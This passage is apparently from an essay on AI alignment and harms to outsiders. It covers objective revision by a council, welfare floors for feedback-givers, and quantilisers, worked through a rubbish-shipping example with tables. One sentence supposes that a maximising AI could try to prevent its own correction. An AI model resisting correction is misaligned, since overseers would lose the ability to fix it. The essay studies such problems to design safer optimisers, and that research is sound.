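The model has only one human, and the paper leaves how to combine several people's preferences to later work. If a council of residents takes the human's place, the theorem guarantees improvement only by the council's standards. A council horrified to learn of the smoke would add the villagers to the objective, but a council that didn't mind the smoke would never add them, however often it revised the objective.

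Letting insiders revise the objective could even push costs onto outsiders. Suppose the AI puts a noisy depot in the north of the city. Residents there complain, the council adds the noise they hear to the objective, and the AI moves the depot east, where the same thing happens. Eventually the AI moves it to the village, and the complaints stop reaching the council because it has no way of hearing from the villagers. The council might easily conclude that the objective is now right.

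Letting villagers trigger a revision would help. The residents of Leonia had no such power over Waze, which left them to report false closures or slow traffic on their own streets. But a revision comes too late for a child who has already breathed in lead, whereas the no-harm rule between countries requires them to assess the risk beforehand.

### A floor for everyone who gives feedback

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to use feedback from many people. Developers usually ask people to compare pairs of responses and then train a model on the pooled answers, which can give minorities too little weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead estimate each person's preferences from that person's own choices. They then calculate how much each person would gain or lose from the model's decisions,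 compared with choosing at random. Finally, they look for the model that produces the highest total welfare while keeping each person's welfare above a floor.

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no to a question that affects ten people. A yes makes nine of them better off by 1 each and the tenth worse off by 4. Compared with tossing a coin, always answering yes gives each of the nine a gain of 0.5 and the tenth a loss of 2, for a total gain of 2.5. If a floor of −1 is set, so that no one can lose more than 1 compared with the coin toss, the model can answer yes at most 75% of the time, and the total gain falls to 1.25. A floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it.

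One method sets a floor on each person's welfare. It was tested on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language models' responses. Some people did worse than they would have under random choice, whether the model maximised total welfare or learned from pooled feedback. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare was lower because meeting the floor for a small number of people reduced others' welfare by more than those few gained. The calculations assume that a fairly simple formula, linear in the features of each option, can represent what people want.

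The method doesn't cover affected people who give no feedback, because without estimated preferences they have neither a weight nor a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a limit on externalities, but it only restricts how much other participants can lose when one is accommodated. Their kidney allocation data record which choices participants preferred, so the calculation includes the participants' welfare but not that of the patients waiting for a kidney.

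Participants who care about outsiders would give them some indirect protection. A designer could also survey the villagers, or estimate their preferences, and set a floor for them. The designer would need to choose that floor carefully. If the AI had to choose between filters and shipping, choosing at random would do the village 150 units of harm on average, so a floor of zero would let the AI ship the rubbish half the time.

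### Optimising less hard

A *quantiliser*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described in 2016, can protect people whom nobody has surveyed or even noticed. It starts from a *base distribution*, such as the probabilities with which the city's human planners would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction, q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula in which a plan above the cut-off with original probability P is chosen with probability P/q, and plans exactly at the cut-off share the remaining probability.

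Suppose the planners start with the probabilities in the first row below, which are the same as in the Boltzmann example, and shipping still does 300 units of harm in the village.

| Fraction kept (q) | Keep | Clean up | Ship | Expected cost to residents | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 96 | 96 |
| 10% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| 1% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 55 | 85 |
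| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 310 |

No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. With q at 10%, the expected harm to the villagers can rise at most tenfold, from 0.3 to 3. The same limit holds for every other outsider and every kind of harm, including harms nobody has measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The apple is very likely to be safe, but a determined search for the highest score might turn up only bad apples.

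When shipping starts at 1% and cleaning up at 9%, the Boltzmann optimiser has no safe range, but a quantiliser with q at 10% still lowers the expected total harm from 98.5 to 85. Cross and colleagues suggest that people might also find a quantiliser easier to correct than a maximiser, since a maximiser could try to prevent the correction.

The quantiliser performs worse than an AI that maximised residents' welfare. With q at 10%, residents bear an expected cost of 59.5, which the maximiser would bring down to 10. The quantiliser also rarely chooses unusual plans, whether good or bad. If one planner in a thousand would think of a sorting method that cost residents 5 and harmed nobody, the quantiliser would choose it only 1% of the time.

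The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. If a harm takes two separate decisions, and each is ten times as likely as before, the harm becomes a hundred times as likely. A city that decides separately about 1,000 loads of rubbish should expect to ship about ten of them, where its planners would have shipped one.

Designers still have to choose q and the base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold for its quantilising agent as given and leaves open how an agent could set its own. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. One obvious source is records of past decisions, which include decisions that exported costs. If the city's planners had shipped rubbish to the village 30% of the time, shipping would fill the whole top tenth, and the quantiliser would ship every load.
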